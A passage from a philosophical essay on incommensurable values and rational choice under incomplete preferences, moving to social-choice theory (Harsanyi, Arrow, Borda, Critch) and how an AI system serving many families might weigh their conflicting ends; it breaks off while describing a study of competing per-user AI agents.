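Dorr and colleagues argue for completeness from the way people use comparative words. If someone says that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, we naturally infer that Kyle's is better. If the papers could be incommensurable, the first statement could be true and the second false. The inference seems valid for any adjective, but people don't make similar inferences about relations that can fail to hold in either direction, such as being part of something. Nobody would infer that your computer is part of my carburettor from the fact that my carburettor is not part of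 your computer.

Their second argument assumes the principle that a good career is better than one that is not good. Suppose that two musical careers differ by $10 a year, and that both are incommensurable with the same legal career. If this can happen at one salary, it should be able to happen at any other. We could then link an excellent musical career to a dreadful one by a long chain of careers, each incommensurable with the next. Somewhere in the chain, a good career would have to be next to one that is not good. But the good one is better under the principle, so the two cannot be incommensurable. It follows that either all the careers in the chain are good or none are, which is absurd.

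An opponent could claim that no good career is incommensurable with one that isn't good. But the same reasoning applies to "very good" and "extremely good", so there would have to be many such lines that incommensurability never crosses, with no independent reason to expect any of them. The alternative is to give up the principle. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlson 2024) responds to the arguments based on it and maintains that some things are incomparable in value. Dorr and colleagues acknowledge in a companion paper that people who dislike the further consequences of completeness may treat them as reasons to reject it.

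They also question the strength of the small improvement argument. The chair of a hiring committee may say that two candidates have equally good CVs. Someone could object that teaching one extra class would have improved the first candidate's CV slightly without making it better than the second's. The objection sounds pedantic because people often use "equally good" loosely. If lines 1 and 3 sound right only when we speak loosely, and line 2 only when we attend to tiny differences, we never accept all three in the same sense.

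These arguments make it harder to say that "better" has gaps. Dorr and colleagues insist only that one of the three familiar relations holds, and they attribute most of the apparent gaps to vagueness. The arguments therefore do not show that anyone could discover how Raz's careers rank.

### What each explanation implies for claim (c)

If ignorance is the explanation, claim (c) is true even for Raz's two careers. A correct ranking exists, and better information could in principle reveal it. Ruth would then have good reason to look for an adviser who knows more about such careers, though she might not be able to learn everything she needs to know.

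If vagueness is the explanation, no single ranking is determinately correct. An adviser could still tell Ruth what is true on every sharpening, for example that L+ is better than L. More knowledge would not settle the rest unless vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can detect, as some philosophers believe. On their view, vagueness is a kind of ignorance.

If the two careers are on a par or incomparable, they have no ranking, so anyone who insists that law or music is better is mistaken. Claim (c) can still be true of many other pairs, since both explanations are compatible with Mozart having been better than Talentlessi.

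The small improvement argument gives good reason to doubt that such options are exactly equal, but it does not show which of the four explanations is right. Ignorance is the least convincing as a general account, because some comparisons stay hard even when we know the relevant facts. Vagueness has the advantage that everyone already accepts it exists, but it cannot rule out parity or incomparability without the collapsing principle. Claim (c) is therefore doubtful for the closest and most varied choices, and Ruth's choice between teaching and the orchestra may well be one of them.

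## How to choose when no option is best

Ruth must answer her offers by the deadline, whichever explanation of incommensurability is right. The teaching post near her father (A) and the touring orchestra (B) may be incomparable, on a par, or ranked in a way nobody can determine. Whether she can choose rationally depends on what it takes to justify a choice.

### Optimising, maximising and comparativism

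On the most familiar standard, optimising, a choice is justified only if it is at least as good as every other option. If A and B are incommensurable, neither is at least as good as the other, so optimising justifies neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if such pairs are common, this standard leaves little room for justified choice.

The economist Amartya Sen proposed a weaker standard, maximising, which permits choosing any option as long as no other option is better. Suppose, as before, that Ruth can say only that the desk job is worse than teaching, the orchestra and the concert hall. Maximising permits any of those three, whereas optimising permits none of the four. The two standards give different results only when some options can't be ranked against each other. If the ranking is complete and nothing is better than A, then A is at least as good as every other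 option, so it is also optimal.

Chang's standard, comparativism, requires some positive relation between the options, and parity counts as one. The table shows what Ruth may choose under each standard if A and B are her only offers.

| How A and B relate | Optimising | Maximising | Comparativism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | A | A | A |
| Equally good | Either | Either | Either |
| On a par | Neither | Either | Either |
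| Incomparable | Neither | Either | Neither |

Maximising and comparativism therefore disagree only about incomparable options. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang distinguishes two kinds of arbitrary selection. When options are equally good, a person can "pick" one within practical reason, because her reasons establish that either will do. When options are incomparable, her reasons support no overall conclusion for her to act on, so she can only "plump" for one, as someone coming off a long fast might grab the nearest food.

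Chang suspects that people find maximising attractive because they generalise from narrower systems of rules. The law does not regulate how often people brush their teeth, so brushing twice a day and brushing three times are both legal by default. But practical reason covers everything people do intentionally, so it leaves nothing to be justified by default.

A maximiser need not rely on defaults, however. Ruth can say that teaching would keep her near her father and that the desk job would be worse. Those are good reasons even if nothing ranks teaching against the orchestra. Under comparativism, her choice would be no better justified than grabbing the nearest food, which seems too harsh. Chang can correctly reply that Ruth's reasons support choosing teaching over the desk job but not over the orchestra. The dispute is over whether a justified choice needs a reason to prefer the chosen option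 to an alternative it can't be ranked against.

### Raz on reasons and the will

In his 1997 essay "Incommensurability and Agency", Raz contrasted two conceptions of human agency. On the rationalist conception, reasons require actions, and a rational person does whatever the balance of reasons favours. Her desires count among those reasons, and incommensurable options are rare anomalies. On the classical conception, which Raz defended, reasons make options eligible. Several options are usually eligible at once, and the person chooses among them by exercising her will, which is not itself another reason.

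Suppose Ruth accepts the teaching post. If her brother asks why, she can say that she wants to be near their father and that she enjoys teaching. If he asks why she chose it over the orchestra, a rationalist expects a further reason. Raz thinks that she may have none, and that she has still acted for good reasons.

Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, objects to the role Raz gives to wanting. In Raz's example, someone can have a pear or a banana for dessert, the two are incomparable, and she wants the pear. Raz says that wanting the pear makes choosing it rational, even though it is not a reason that bears on how the fruits compare. Chang replies that if wanting the pear is relevant to what the chooser should choose, it should have counted from the start, and the pear may simply be better. If it was not relevant, bringing it in now changes the question the chooser was trying to answer.

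The dilemma works if Raz needs to show that she had most reason to choose the pear, but on the classical conception he doesn't. The pear's sweetness makes it eligible, and her wanting it explains why she ate it and left the banana. However, Raz must give up the idea, which Chang thinks common sense supports, that people facing hard choices sometimes rightly conclude that they have most reason to choose one option.

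### Sartre's student and the power to commit

Sartre's student had to choose between staying with his mother, who had already lost one son to the war, and joining the Free French. His case is a harder test than choosing a piece of fruit, because whichever option he chose, he would lose something it could not replace. The philosopher James Griffin warns that feeling such a loss does not show that the options are incommensurable, since someone who clearly prefers two scoops of vanilla to one of chocolate may still miss the chocolate.

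Sartre held that no reasons or values existed before the student chose. For Raz, the student had strong reasons on each side, and either choice was eligible. Chang agrees that the student had reasons, but thinks that if his options were on a par, he could give himself a new reason rather than just select an option.

Chang divides reasons by their source. Given reasons come from outside the will, such as the fact that the student's mother needs him. Will-based reasons exist because a person commits to something, which Chang describes as putting one's very self behind it. If the student commits himself to his mother's needs, the fact that she needs him becomes a will-based reason as well as a given one, and he may then have most reason to stay. If he commits himself to the liberation of France instead, he may have most reason to go.

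Chang distinguishes commitments from promises. A promise needs a recipient, and it gives the promisor a reason because of a general principle about keeping one's word. A person can commit alone, and the commitment doesn't depend on any such principle to give a reason. Chang argues that beliefs, desires, intentions and plans cannot explain what committing is. To commit is to will that something be a reason. People who do this assume they can succeed, much as someone who stipulates a word's meaning assumes the word will then have it.

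If people can make reasons at will, it seems they could justify anything. Chang raises this objection against followers of Kant who ground all practical reasons in the will, since they struggle to explain why a person could not will himself a reason to maim or murder. In her own view, will-based reasons can decide a choice only when the given reasons are on a par, so the student could not make it right to inform on his neighbours by committing himself to the occupiers.

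That answers the charge that will-based reasons could justify anything, but a smaller difficulty remains. When the student asks what to commit himself to, his given reasons have already run out and the will-based reason does not yet exist. Nothing guides the commitment, so the arbitrariness has only moved there from the choice. Chang would not regard this as a defect, because she thinks that people make themselves into particular agents at this point, and that someone whose reasons were all given to him would be a slave to them.

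Her account also lets one fact count twice, which is close to what she criticised in Raz. She can say that a commitment is a new source of reasons, whereas the wish for a pear was there all along. This difference is real only if committing is more than wanting something firmly, and that claim is the most disputable part of her theory.

People can drift instead of committing, taking the option that is easiest or that will please their parents without standing behind any feature of it. Chang remarks that "law schools are populated with drifters," but she thinks drifting is also rational when options are on a par.

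### The money pump

Maximising permits either choice between incommensurable options, and critics argue that this permits too much. Let A+ be the teaching post with a yearly travel allowance of $600. It is better than A, the same post without the allowance, but neither version is better or worse than the orchestra, B. Ruth has accepted A+ when a series of further offers arrives:

1. She may exchange A+ for B. Since B is not worse than A+, she may swap.
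2. She may exchange B for A. Since A is not worse than B, she may swap again.
3. She may have A+ back for a fee of $100. A+ is better than A even after the fee, so she pays.

She now holds what she began with but is $100 poorer, and the offers can start again. Even before paying, she had gone from A+ to A, which she ranks lower.

This trap is weaker than the earlier one for circular preferences, in which Ruth wanted every swap. Here she could have refused the first two. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) note in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against circular preferences. Still, a theory of rational choice that permits each of her steps appears to permit a pointless loss.

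Nien-hê Hsieh replies that someone who keeps switching careers has misunderstood what makes a career worth choosing. A career goes well only if a person stays with it and shows some commitment to it, so constant switching is much like choosing neither. Ruth may also come to care more about what teaching offers once she has begun, and the orchestra will then no longer compare with it as it did before. This reply is convincing for careers but less so for options that need no devotion, such as two paintings to hang in the hall. It also does not help if Ruth receives all three offers on one afternoon, before she has taught any lessons.

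Broome doubts that choosing always adds value in this way. He argues that when Ruth gives up A+ for B, she also decides in favour of B over anything worse than A+, including A. Her first decision already settles the second offer, so she should refuse it. She may change her mind, provided she repudiates her first decision. If she endorses both decisions, Broome says, she is "in a puzzling condition".

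His reply covers paintings as well as careers, but it makes rational choice depend on the chooser's history. Suppose another cellist has the same values as Ruth but got her place in the orchestra directly, without ever turning down A+. She can rationally accept A but Ruth cannot, even though their offers and prospects are now identical. Broome's reply also implies that someone who sincerely repudiates every decision can go on losing money without being irrational. He accepts this because he denies that it is always irrational to end up worse off than one could have been.

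Chang replies that Ruth can commit herself to the orchestra when she takes it. This gives her a will-based reason to stay, so A and B are no longer on equal terms. But in *Hard Choices*, Chang insists that a commitment does not bind a person in the future, and that they can undo it the next moment if they can no longer put themselves behind it. Ruth is therefore protected only while she stays committed, and someone who drifts into an option without committing is never protected.

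Chang contrasts commitment with resolute choice, the decision theorists' term for adopting a plan that takes account of one's past decisions and sticking to it. Ruth could resolve never to accept anything worse than an option she has already given up. That would stop the pump at the second offer without requiring her to rank teaching against the orchestra. She would have to keep to the plan even when A, considered by itself, looked no worse than what she had. But it makes more sense to look for her mistake in the whole series of choices than in any single one, as with Tenenbaum's baker, who does nothing wrong at any one moment and still ends up without a cake.

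### Hare's coin

Chance raises a different problem, because it can make two rules that seem sound conflict over a single choice. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes preferences like Ruth's, where "mild sweetening" of one option does not settle the choice. Let B+ be the orchestra with the $600 allowance. Suppose Ruth must apply through one of two agencies, X or Y, which will each assign her a post by the toss of the same fair coin.

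| Agency | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | A+ | B+ |
| Y | B | A |

One argument for X starts with an imaginary third agency that gives B+ on heads and A+ on tails. This agency is better than Y however the coin lands, since B+ is better than B and A+ is better than A. It also offers the same chances of the same posts as X, and Ruth does not care which side of the coin goes with which post, so X must be better than Y too.

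The other argument supports a free choice between X and Y. If the coin lands heads, X gives A+ and Y gives B, and Ruth doesn't prefer A+ to B. If it lands tails, X gives B+ and Y gives A, and she has no preference there either. She knows before the toss that, once she has seen the coin, she won't prefer what X gives her, so it is hard to see why she should have to prefer X now.

The first argument depends only on the chances of getting each post, not on which result of the toss produces it. The second compares the two agencies result by result. They could not conflict in this way if Ruth's preferences were complete. If she ranked every pair and did not prefer X's post on either result, then Y's post would be at least as good on both, and Y would be at least as good overall. Because her preferences have gaps, not preferring X's post does not imply that Y's is at least as good.

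Hare concludes that Ruth should take the sugar, meaning X. Miriam Schoenfield disagrees, arguing that a rule requiring X would force people into choices they know will bring no improvement in value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little consensus on the question.

Francis and Gustafsson side with Hare, arguing that people cannot always adopt the attitudes they know they will have once fully informed. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. Ruth knows that after the toss she will prefer one result to the other, but before it she should be indifferent between the gambles. Anyone who says she may defer to her later lack of preference needs to explain why that attitude carries over to the earlier choice when others do not.

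They also offer a direct argument that Ruth should not care which side of the coin brings which post. Their illustration uses an apple, an orange and some poison. With a fair coin, nobody minds whether heads brings the apple and tails the poison or the other way round, and the same goes for the orange and the poison. These pairs involve no hard comparison, since poison is worse than either fruit in every respect. Now take three equally likely results and rearrange the prizes two at a time:

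| Gamble | First result | Second result | Third result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each step swaps the poison with one of the fruits, so a person should be indifferent between each gamble and the next, and therefore between the first and the last. The first and last gambles differ only in that the apple and the orange have changed places. If she can ignore the third result, where both gambles give poison, she should not mind which result brings the apple and which the orange. The same reasoning applies to A and B, and once Ruth is indifferent in this way, the argument for X succeeds. Someone could reject the argument by denying that she may ignore results on which two gambles agree, but that is a lot to give up to keep the freedom to choose Y.

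### Whether incomplete preferences survive

Taking X leaves a separate problem unsolved. Ruth earlier preferred the concert hall to a coin toss between teaching and the orchestra, although she did not prefer it to either job. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) explains how this case differs from Hare's. Negative Dominance allows her to prefer one option to another only if she prefers at least one of the first option's prizes to one of the second's. In Hare's case, X can give A+, which she prefers to Y's prize A, so she may prefer X even though A+ and A come up on different results. In the concert hall case there is no such pair, so Negative Dominance rules out her preference.

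Lederman's example is Mira, who loves both marbles and matchsticks. She could give up two marbles for four matchsticks, or two matchsticks for four marbles, but she has no preference between either trade and keeping what she has. Now someone offers to toss a coin and carry out one of the two trades. On average she would gain one marble and one matchstick, which she would gladly accept as a gift. Independence, together with some modest assumptions about how she values each collection, requires her to prefer the toss to keeping what she has. Yet Mira doesn't enjoy gambling for its own sake, and if she could choose directly among all three options, she could be without a preference. It seems bizarre that she must prefer the toss once the two trades are available only by chance.

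Francis and Gustafsson use a case with the same structure to support the opposite verdict. A new employee can choose either a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of vacation or an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days. If each extra dollar matters to her as much as the last, and so does each extra day off, she can sensibly prefer the fixed package because it beats the gamble's average on both counts, even if she wouldn't prefer it to either of the gamble's outcomes. They conclude that Negative Dominance fetishizes overall rankings and neglects the considerations behind them.

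*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) extends the problem to choices that affect several people. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and remain so even if the artist's life is slightly improved. Suppose also that one coin toss decides which life each of two people will have.

| Lottery | Person | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Artist | Banker |
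| 1 | Second | Banker | Artist |
| 2 | First | Better artist | Banker |
| 2 | Second | Better artist | Banker |

Lottery 1 always produces one ordinary artist and one banker. Lottery 2 gives each person the same chance of a banker's life, but replaces the chance of an ordinary artist's life with the chance of a better one, so it is the better prospect for both. But its possible outcomes are two better artists or two bankers, and neither seems better than one ordinary artist and one banker. If a lottery can be better only when one of its outcomes is better, Lottery 2 is not better than Lottery 1.

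Tarsney and colleagues present this as an argument that all outcomes are comparable. They think the most natural response for a defender of incomparability is to reject Negative Dominance. Someone like Broome, who attributes the gaps in comparability to vagueness, can easily do this. But a defender who rejects it must also give up the view that Ruth may choose Y in Hare's case, because the principle behind that permission implies Negative Dominance.

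Another way out is to keep Negative Dominance and weaken Independence. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* shows that a reasonably strong theory of this sort is consistent. The theory values a gamble at its average when a person can rank all the gamble's prizes against each other, and it allows Mira to refuse the toss when she cannot. It also requires Ruth to take X. Lederman wants an explanation of why Independence should fail in just these cases, and says he has no preference among the possible responses. Doody (2021), in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, also shows that several plausible constraints on a decision theory for incomplete preferences cannot all hold.

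None of these results shows that preferences must be complete. Lederman regards his puzzle as weak evidence that they must be. If Mira knows that neither trade is better for her than what she has, he cannot see what reason anyone could give her to form a preference. He also suggests that "better" may mean one thing when it compares lives and another when it compares gambles. Disagreement about the worth of casino bets would not make anyone doubt that bundles of dollar bills have a definite order of worth, and trouble with gambles may likewise reveal little about lives.

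Incomplete preferences can still be rational, but a person who has them must give up at least one attractive rule about gambles. Negative Dominance seems the best one to give up. The vacation example gives a clear reason for preferring a package to a gamble without preferring it to either prize, and nobody has yet offered as good a reason to reject Independence.

### Trade-offs that nobody could have found

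Suppose Ruth takes the teaching post. On her original scores she has given up seven points of music for five of care, so an observer can infer that a point of care was worth at least 1.4 points of music to her. Had she joined the orchestra, the observer would have inferred, with equal justification, that the rate was at most 1.4. If Raz is right, and the two posts were incommensurable, no such rate existed before she chose, so she could not have calculated it from her ends or discovered it by thinking harder about what care and music are worth.

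Raz and Chang disagree about what follows Ruth's choice. For Raz, she has used her will within the limits set by her reasons, and she may choose differently the next time care and music conflict. For Chang, if Ruth has committed herself to her father, his needs give her an additional reason the next time too, for as long as she stands by the commitment. She then has a reason for the rate, though she created that reason by committing herself.

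Claim (b) therefore needs a further restriction. The argument for it relied on the assumption that anyone who sets a rate for a reason must judge that what she gains is worth what she gives up, or has the stronger claim on her. Ruth still needs such judgements to reject the desk job and to recognise that teaching and the orchestra are both worth choosing. These judgements narrow the range of acceptable rates but do not select one. Within that range, a better calculator or a wiser judge of value could not settle the choice by finding something she had missed. Another person or a machine could choose for her, but only by exercising a will of its own, if it has one, or by applying a rule that her reasons did not supply.

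## Serving many people's ends at once

Ruth can settle a hard choice by exercising her own will because the life at stake is hers, but an AI system that allocates home-care visits among several hundred families cannot settle their conflicts that way. Its designers may hope that it can avoid judging what the families' ends are worth by asking each family to rank the possible schedules and combining the answers into one group ranking. Two theorems from the 1950s show what combining them requires.

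### Harsanyi's theorem

One way to combine people's preferences is to add up their utilities. The economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the best-known argument for doing so. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out his theorem for a fixed group of people, with three axioms:

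- Each person's ranking of lotteries meets the conditions of expected utility theory, including completeness.
- The group's ranking of lotteries meets them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group. If it is also better for someone, it is better for the group.

It follows that group utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, with every weight a greater than zero.

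The third axiom makes the group indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, so the group's utility depends only on each member's expected utility. A half-and-half mixture of two lotteries gives each member the average of their expected utilities from the two, and the second axiom requires the group's utility to average in the same way. Only a weighted sum, plus a constant, does this for every possible mixture. The weights are positive because a gain for one person that leaves nobody else worse off must count as a gain for the group.

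The theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose Ann's utility is 10 for schedule P and 0 for schedule Q, while Ben's is 0 for P and 6 for Q. If the agent adds these numbers, P wins by 10 to 6. But the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so doubling all Ben's numbers represents his preferences equally well, including those between gambles. Q then wins by 12 to 10, although neither person's preferences have changed. On the original scales, the agent should choose Q if Ben's weight is more than one and two-thirds times Ann's, and the axioms do not determine whether it is.

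The agent could instead set everyone's worst schedule at 0 and best at 1. P and Q would then tie. Suppose Ann would miss her insulin without the visit, while Ben would only have to do his own shopping. The rule would still count these losses as equal. Whoever adopted it has made that comparison for them, even though the rule looks neutral.

Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum, but defends him against a different objection from Amartya Sen and John Weymark, that utilities derived from gambles need not measure how well someone's life is going. Greaves replies that before decision theory, the word "well-being" probably did not refer to any one numerical scale, so Harsanyi had no definite quantity to confuse with utility. If this is right, it helps us compare Ann's gains with each other, but not with Ben's.

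### Arrow's theorem

An agent that could not compare strengths of preference between people might use only the order in which each person ranks the options. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that this was all the usable information there was, because adding one person's utility to another's seemed to him to make no sense. He asked which procedures could turn any set of individual rankings into a group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions he imposed:

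- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works whatever the individual rankings are.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences always become the group's.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.

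Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five when there are at least three options and at least two people.

Majority voting on each pair of options fails the second condition. Suppose three families rank three schedules from best to worst. The first ranks them P, Q, R, the second Q, R, P, and the third R, P, Q. Two of the three prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P. Whichever schedule the agent picks, most of the families would prefer one of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this in 1785, and Arrow showed that the problem extends far beyond majority voting.

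The first theorem therefore requires a way to compare one person's utility with another's, and the second shows what happens to an agent that tries to do without one. Harsanyi began a tradition of basing these comparisons on people's own "extended" preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and another person in another. But these preferences may differ from person to person, and someone then has to combine them. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman 2017) shows that combining them leads to a problem like Arrow's, and recommends giving up the independence condition.

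### One person's ends as voters

Arrow's proof does not require the rankings to belong to different people. Ruth's three ends can take the place of the three families, with P, Q and R as jobs. If the jobs rank P, Q, R for care; Q, R, P for music; and R, P, Q for income, then P is better than Q for two of her three ends, Q is better than R for two, and R is better than P for two.

Hedden and Muñoz (2023), in *Dimensions of value*, treat different people's welfare as one example of the separate dimensions along which something can be good. Their main principle is that an option is better overall than any option it dominates. Applied to people, this is close to Harsanyi's third axiom. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, develop the analogy between combining such dimensions and combining people's preferences.

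A dictator among Ruth's ends would be one that always prevailed, like Loyola's service to God. Once several people each have several ends, either a person or an end can be a dictator. *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* considers a favourable case, in which, for each end, the options can be placed along a line so that everyone likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. Even then, any procedure that meets conditions like Arrow's makes one end dominant.

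Unlike the families, Ruth may be able to say that a large gain in care is worth a small loss of music. If so, she has more to go on than three rankings, and Arrow's theorem no longer applies. But that information is a trade-off rate, which means-end reasoning could not give her. Walasek and Brown (2023) doubt that people have a universal scale of value for such comparisons, and point out that without one, Arrow's theorem also constrains individual choice.

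### When voting rules disagree

Any agent that relies on rankings alone has to break one of Arrow's conditions, and different rules break different ones. Suppose three people rank the options P, Q, R and two rank them Q, R, P. P is the majority's choice, with three first places out of five. The Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third:

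| Option | From the three | From the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| Q | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| R | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

Q now wins. A supporter of the Borda count can argue that two people rank P last and nobody ranks Q last, while a supporter of majority rule can argue that most people prefer P to Q and that R is irrelevant to that comparison.

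The Borda count breaks the independence condition. If the two people in the minority changed their ranking from Q, R, P to Q, P, R, then P would win with eight points while Q stayed at seven, although nobody would have changed their order of P and Q. If Q, P, R were their true ranking, the two would therefore have a reason to pretend that they like R better than P. The choice of rule matters for AI because training a language model on many people's preferences can amount to using a Borda count without anyone having chosen it.

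### Priority for the better predictor

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees about how likely each outcome is. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes two people with different beliefs who build a machine to act for both of them. They want it to follow a Pareto-optimal policy, with each person judging the policies by their own beliefs.

In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red rather than green to the robot, while Bob is 90% sure of the reverse. If the robot always splits the cake, each of them expects 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. They both prefer this second policy, though neither cares about the colour.

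A robot whose weights stayed fixed after it saw the cake could not follow this policy. It would always split the cake if the weights were roughly equal, and always favour the same person if they were lopsided. Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal machine must multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person's beliefs assigned to what the machine has observed. With equal starting weights and a red cake, the weights become nine to one in Alice's favour. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for splitting it. If Alice and Bob had shared the same beliefs, their relative weights would not have changed and Harsanyi's formula would have applied. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares the process to settling a bet.

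This result makes it harder to see the weights as a measure of what people's ends are worth. Suppose two families disagree about whether the winter will be icy, and a Pareto-optimal system serves both. If ice comes, the system must give more weight to the family that expected it, even if the other family now needs the visits more. Both families would have agreed to this in the autumn, each expecting to benefit. Greaves reports a relevant objection from Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who argue that people are sovereign over their tastes but that their beliefs about facts do not deserve the same deference. A public body could reasonably refuse to let families' care depend on whose weather forecast was right.

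A policy that serves only Alice is also Pareto-optimal, and Critch does not claim to have found a fair one. Alice and Bob have to bargain over the starting weights.

### Boot on public choice

Public bodies usually have to choose the weights for different values themselves, rather than leave them to bargaining, and justify the choice to people who lose by it. Boot, in *Problems of Incommensurability*, argues that many philosophers, including Chang, Richardson and Sen, underestimate how hard this is. Sen wrote that there may be no problem in deciding what to do if our weights are "clear enough", but Boot replies that the problem is finding the right weights.

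He accepts that many choices are easy even when the values at stake share no unit. He thinks options resist comparison only if, in addition, neither value is definitely more important than the other and the options differ significantly in both. A society with basic liberties and sufficient wealth is better than a richer one without those liberties, because liberty matters more once wealth is sufficient. A society with much more liberty is also better than one with only trivially more equality, other things being equal.

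Boot's main example meets all the conditions. Five hundred patients have a serious form of a disease, another 500 have a less serious form, and the budget covers treatment for only 500 people. The patients with the serious form need treatment more, but each would gain only one quality-adjusted life year, equivalent to one year in full health, while each of the others would gain two. Treating the sicker group would produce 500 such years, and treating the other group would produce 1,000. Boot holds that in cases like this neither policy is better and the two are not even roughly equal, so need and benefit have no determinate weights. To the extent that the decision depends on weighing them, nobody can justify it completely and impartially.

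He uses "impartially" to mean without relying on a particular outlook, intuition or preference. Public choice differs most from Ruth's choice in this respect. Raz can say that Ruth chose the teaching post because she wanted it, and Chang can say that she committed herself to her father. An official who told 500 untreated patients that he had committed himself to the others would give them a poor reason. He could truthfully say that the others' claim was no weaker than theirs, but this wouldn't explain why he chose the others over them.

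### Fair procedures

If the official drew 500 of the 1,000 names by lottery, every patient would have an even chance of treatment, and the expected gain would be 750 quality-adjusted years. He could explain to the patients who weren't chosen that they had the same chance as everyone else, without saying whether need matters more than benefit. Taking turns, voting and dividing hours equally can also be fair without anyone comparing the ends people pursue.

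Someone still has to judge which procedure to use, and Arrow described his own conditions as "value judgments". But this judgement is about how to treat people who disagree, and it leaves open which of them is right about what matters. A family can therefore believe that a vote was fair but its result was a mistake, and can accept the result without changing its mind about what the visits are worth.

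In practice the two judgements are hard to keep apart. If an official already knows how the five people in the Borda example rank the options, he can get P by choosing majority rule or Q by choosing the Borda count. He would then be judging their ends while appearing only to choose a procedure. This is much harder to do if the rule is fixed before anyone knows the rankings and covers a long series of decisions.

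A procedure also needs limits. If the less serious patients stood to gain only a day of health each, a lottery between the two groups would be absurd. Before drawing any names, the official has to judge that both claims are substantial and that neither clearly outweighs the other. This is a judgement of worth, though a much rougher one than a set of weights would need.

Even a rule that seems to require no comparison can fail. One such rule is to make any change that benefits someone and leaves nobody else worse off. Hedden and Muñoz use a case of Hare's to show how this rule can fail when some of the lives a person could lead cannot be ranked. Suppose three people could each become a teacher, a slightly better-paid teacher or an orchestral player, and both teaching jobs are incommensurable with the orchestral one.

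| Person | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Orchestra | Better-paid teacher | Teacher |
| Second | Teacher | Orchestra | Better-paid teacher |
| Third | Better-paid teacher | Teacher | Orchestra |

Moving from Plan 2 to Plan 1 benefits the third person and makes nobody worse off. Moving from Plan 1 to Plan 3 does the same for the second person, and moving from Plan 3 back to Plan 2 does the same for the first. An agent that made every such move would cycle through the plans forever. Hedden and Muñoz conclude that an option that is better for one person and incommensurable for the rest may not be better overall. An agent that accepts this conclusion escapes the cycle but needs another way to choose among the three plans.

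### Standards for a role

A triage nurse follows standards that the public and her profession accept for that role, such as treating the most urgent cases first, regardless of who complains loudest. She does not add up the preferences of everyone in the waiting room. Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors have proposed that AI systems should likewise meet standards that the affected people agree on for each role, instead of maximising an aggregate of preferences.

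*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences may be the wrong starting point. A preference ordering records what someone ranks higher but not why. If a person puts her career before her relationships, her ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. When two groups disagree about limits on speech, each can give reasons that the other can answer, but a table of preferences makes the dispute look like a difference in taste. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems and institutions to use "thick models of value", which represent values and social norms together with the reasons behind them. They admit that this approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

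An agreed standard for home-care visits might give priority to people who cannot safely take their medicine, then divide the remaining hours equally. Families with very different ends could accept this standard, and the system could apply it without information about what each family would give up for an extra visit. The system could also disregard a preference that a neighbour should get less.

But a standard that puts medicine before company already contains a trade-off. The people who agreed to the standard made that trade-off, so the system does not have to, which is an advantage if the people affected had a say. The standard may not settle every case. If two people both need help with their medicine and only one hour is left, the system needs another rule or must ask someone. If the families disagree about the standard, they have to vote or bargain over it, which brings back the earlier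 difficulties at a more general level.

### A separate agent for each person

The last proposal is to give each person their own agent, so that no agent would have to rank one user's ends against another's. Critch expects people to fall back on this if they cannot agree on a shared machine, and warns that their separate machines may then compete.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested the arrangement with up to five AI models in 77 scenarios. In every scenario several users drew on one limited resource. The scenarios covered four settings:

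- Researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs.
- Programmers competed to get corrections into a piece of software before a deadline.
- Urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic.
- Groups shared a food order or a booking, and one member made a particular request.

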